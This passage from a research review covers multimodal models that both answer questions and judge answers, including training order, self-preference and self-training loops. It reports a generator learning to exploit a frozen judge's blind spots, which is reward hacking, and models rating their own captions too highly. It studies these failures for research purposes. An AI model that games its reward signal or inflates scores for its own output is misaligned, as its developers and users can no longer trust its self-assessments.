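The experiment doesn't isolate perception, though. Once every answer in a group has the right format, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, so training on format alone is a much weaker treatment. Training with random preference labels would be a better control. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning even when the rewards are spurious. The model's score also fell slightly, from 49.3 to 48.2, on Blind, a test of seeing simple shapes.

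Wang and colleagues also tracked judging and answering during training. Both improved for about the first 200 steps. Judging then fluctuated, while answering peaked around step 350 and began to decline, possibly from overfitting. The early correlation is weak evidence that improving one skill improves the other, because any two skills that improve with training will rise together. The later decline shows that a developer can't use judging scores alone to decide when to stop training.

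### Which skill to train first

Wang and colleagues also combined the judging data with ThinkLite's questions in different orders. The averages for the untrained model are calculated from its individual scores.

| Training | Answering (22 benchmarks) | Judging (2 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Answering only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
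| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training on judging improved the model's answers, but training on answering lowered its judging score to 57.2, from the 61.3 the base model gets when it responds directly. Training on answering and then on judging gave the best overall result. Its lead of 0.8 points over training on answering alone is small, and the additional 40,000 examples could explain some of it.

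Imitating GPT's written judgments, as the original LLaVA-Critic did, worked much less well, raising the judging score by about one point at most. Scores on general visual questions fell from 58.6 to between 56.0 and 57.1, and chart scores fell by about two points. Wang and colleagues say this training substantially harmed the model's answers, but scores for reasoning about images and video rose, so the overall average barely changed.

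Text-only experiments support the idea that learning to judge answers improves a model's own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. A program supplied the correct verdicts.

| Model size | Solving, after solving practice | Solving, after judging practice | Judging, untrained | Judging, after solving practice | Judging, after judging practice |
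|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on judging improved solving about as much as training on solving did. It also led to shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 for the 7B model. Training on solving had no consistent effect on judging. The transfer from judging to solving is less surprising here than in LLaVA-Critic-R1, because a verdict on a solution gives some information about the answer to that problem, while a preference between two descriptions of a photograph gives none about a geometry problem.

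The best order for training a model to judge and to solve remains unsettled. Duo and colleagues trained a text model to judge first and then to solve. It averaged 79.8% on mathematics, compared with 76.1% after solving practice for the same number of steps, and its responses were 42% shorter on average. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, judging first gave no advantage over answering practice alone. The results may differ because Duo and colleagues' model judged solutions to the same kind of problem it later had to solve.

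### Solving the problem before judging it

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two skills in a single task. Its evaluator, also called PhyCritic, answers a question about the physical world, such as what a robot should do next, before it compares two other answers. With the toy train, it would count the cars first and then use its own count as a reference.

Training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had two stages:

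1. The model practises on 800 questions with known answers for 80 steps of GRPO.
2. It then practises on 3,258 pairs of answers for 300 steps. For each pair it writes its own answer, compares the two candidates and gives a verdict.

The second stage uses this reward:

reward = 0.2 × own answer correct + 0.7 × verdict correct + 0.1 × format

The table compares PhyCritic with models that had other kinds of training for the same number of steps.

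| Training | Judging answers to physical questions | Answering physical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 54.3% |
| Answering only | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Judging only | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| Both, mixed together | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| PhyCritic's two stages | 68.0% | 63.9% |

PhyCritic judged slightly better than GPT-4o (64.7%) but worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (78.2%). Training only on judging raised the answering score by 2.8 points, so some skill carried over here too. But training only on answering raised it by 8.8 points, out of PhyCritic's total gain of 9.6. PhyCritic's second training stage also rewards the model's own answers, so the remaining 0.8 points may not come from judging.

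It is less certain that solving the problem first improves the verdict. Without that step, judging accuracy fell to 64.4%, a difference of only about eight of the test's 225 pairs. Xiong and colleagues found that PhyCritic's verdicts were more often right when its own answers were right, and that training strengthened this link. A miscount in its own answer is therefore likely to make its verdict wrong. The method also needs known answers for training, which rules out most open-ended requests.

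One comparison in the paper shows that learning to judge can instead leave a model slightly worse at answering questions unlike those in its training. UnifiedReward-Think is a general evaluator that other researchers trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. It scores 73.8% on VL-RewardBench, up from 53.2% for the base model, but its score for answering physical questions is 51.8%, down from 54.3%.

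### The case for one model in both roles, and its blind spots

Using one model to both answer and evaluate saves work, and it might also let the model's judgment improve along with its answers, whereas a fixed evaluator's judgment stays the same. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes the cycle that developers hope for in text models. The model labels its answers by majority vote, then uses its own judgment to filter out wrong answers that won the vote. Training on the cleaner labels improves its answers, which then give it better material for learning to judge.

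The main objection is that a model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it answers, as Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images showed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 37 text models. The study measured how much more accurate a model's answers became after a judge filtered them. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when the judge was another model from the same family, and largest when the judge came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

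The gain from self-judgment was small partly because the models already checked their own work. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, which left fewer mistakes for a second check to find.

### Favouring one's own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves. A strong model's answers may be better than others, so a high score alone doesn't prove self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a trusted judgment of each answer from the score the model gave it.

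In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) used other models' scores for comparison. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 images, and every model scored every caption. The researchers rescaled the scores so that strict and lenient evaluators were comparable. For each model's captions, they then calculated how many standard deviations each evaluator's average score was above or below the mean of all twelve evaluators.

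Every model rated its own captions above that mean. When the evaluators also had human captions for reference, the excess ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with twelve evaluators. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, and Gemini gave it a perfect score. But standard deviations don't show how large the bias is in points, because a small difference produces a high figure if the other evaluators nearly agree.

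The bias can extend to related models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training data or design. Averaging the scores of a panel of five evaluators, weighted to match human ratings, nearly eliminated the bias towards individual models. Without human references, InternVL2.5-8B's excess for its own captions was 3.03, while the panel's for the same captions was 0.34. The panel's scores matched human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o's did on one set of captions and slightly worse on another.

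*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used leading language models to grade answers that included their own, and found no strong sign that they favoured answers from their own model families. Self-preference might be weaker here because judging whether an answer is safe leaves less room for taste than judging a caption.

### Training on one's own verdicts

A shared blind spot does more harm when a model trains on its own scores. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied this in models that can both generate and interpret images. The model generates several images from a description, scores how well each one matches, and trains on those scores with GRPO.

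Chen and Pan compared two judges. One was a frozen copy of the part of the model that interprets images. The other shared the generator's weights, so it changed whenever the generator did.

| Result after training | Frozen judge | Judge with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a test of following descriptions | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench, a similar test | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
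| Judge's ability to rank good pictures above bad ones (0.5 is chance, 0.812 at the start) | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The model's own scores rose in both arrangements while independent measures of quality fell. The pictures still looked normal and varied, but they followed the descriptions less closely, with a white truck becoming a van, for example. With the frozen judge, the generator had learned to exploit the judge's fixed blind spots, a form of reward hacking. When the two shared weights, training the generator also damaged the judge.

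Freezing the judge doesn't work for long either. As the generator changed, the frozen judge's correlation with a panel of independent evaluators fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time. Over five rounds, the best correlation after an update fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

### Anchoring the judge to something outside

Chen and Pan fixed the process by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and sending a few pictures to independent evaluators. They mostly chose pictures that the current model scored much higher than the frozen judge did, and used the independent scores to correct the others. Two image generators did better on both benchmarks when one picture in 16 was checked this way than when independent evaluators scored every picture. That result also depended on a richer form of self-scoring, in which the judge rated several noisy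 versions of each picture.

Many methods described as self-rewarding contain some outside check. *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (2025) calculates its reward partly with separate, frozen models that compare text with images, detect objects and check for contradictions. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a model create answers of deliberately different quality, then train it only on its judgments that match the intended quality.

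Other methods reward agreement among a model's own answers. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several and warns that these rewards can become less accurate during training. It instead uses a visual checker to test each claim in a description separately, and scores the description by the share of checks it passes. A description that gives a mug the wrong colour and position might pass six of eight checks, for a score of 0.75.

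Simple checks can determine whether a model improves or declines when it trains on its own answers. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a text model trained for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a harder test fell from 45.5% to 41.4% with no checks, levelled off at around 47% when only the final answer had to be correct, and reached 51.2% when the reasoning also had to pass checks, such as checks of its arithmetic. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* likewise found that simple checks on the generator's own candidates were the only form of supervision that made its evaluator more useful in practice.

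These results may not carry over to other tasks. Jiang (2026) points out in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that researchers design and test each self-improvement method for one kind of task. Jiang calls for comparisons at equal budgets to test whether self-improvement itself causes the gains.

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows how a method can fail on a new task even with an outside evaluator. Small Qwen models wrote four answers to each question, Gemini picked the best and worst, and the models trained on those pairs with DPO. On MathVista, one model improved by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, six combinations of model and evaluator gained an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but lost 1.4 on new ones.

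Lin then kept only the pairs in which Gemini gave the preferred answer a confidence of at least 0.9. This turned the average loss on new questions into a gain of 1.0 point, and all six combinations did better than without the filter. The test had only 200 new questions, so each result is uncertain. Training on pairs chosen using the known correct answers gained only 0.8 points, which suggests a perfect evaluator would not have helped much on this task.
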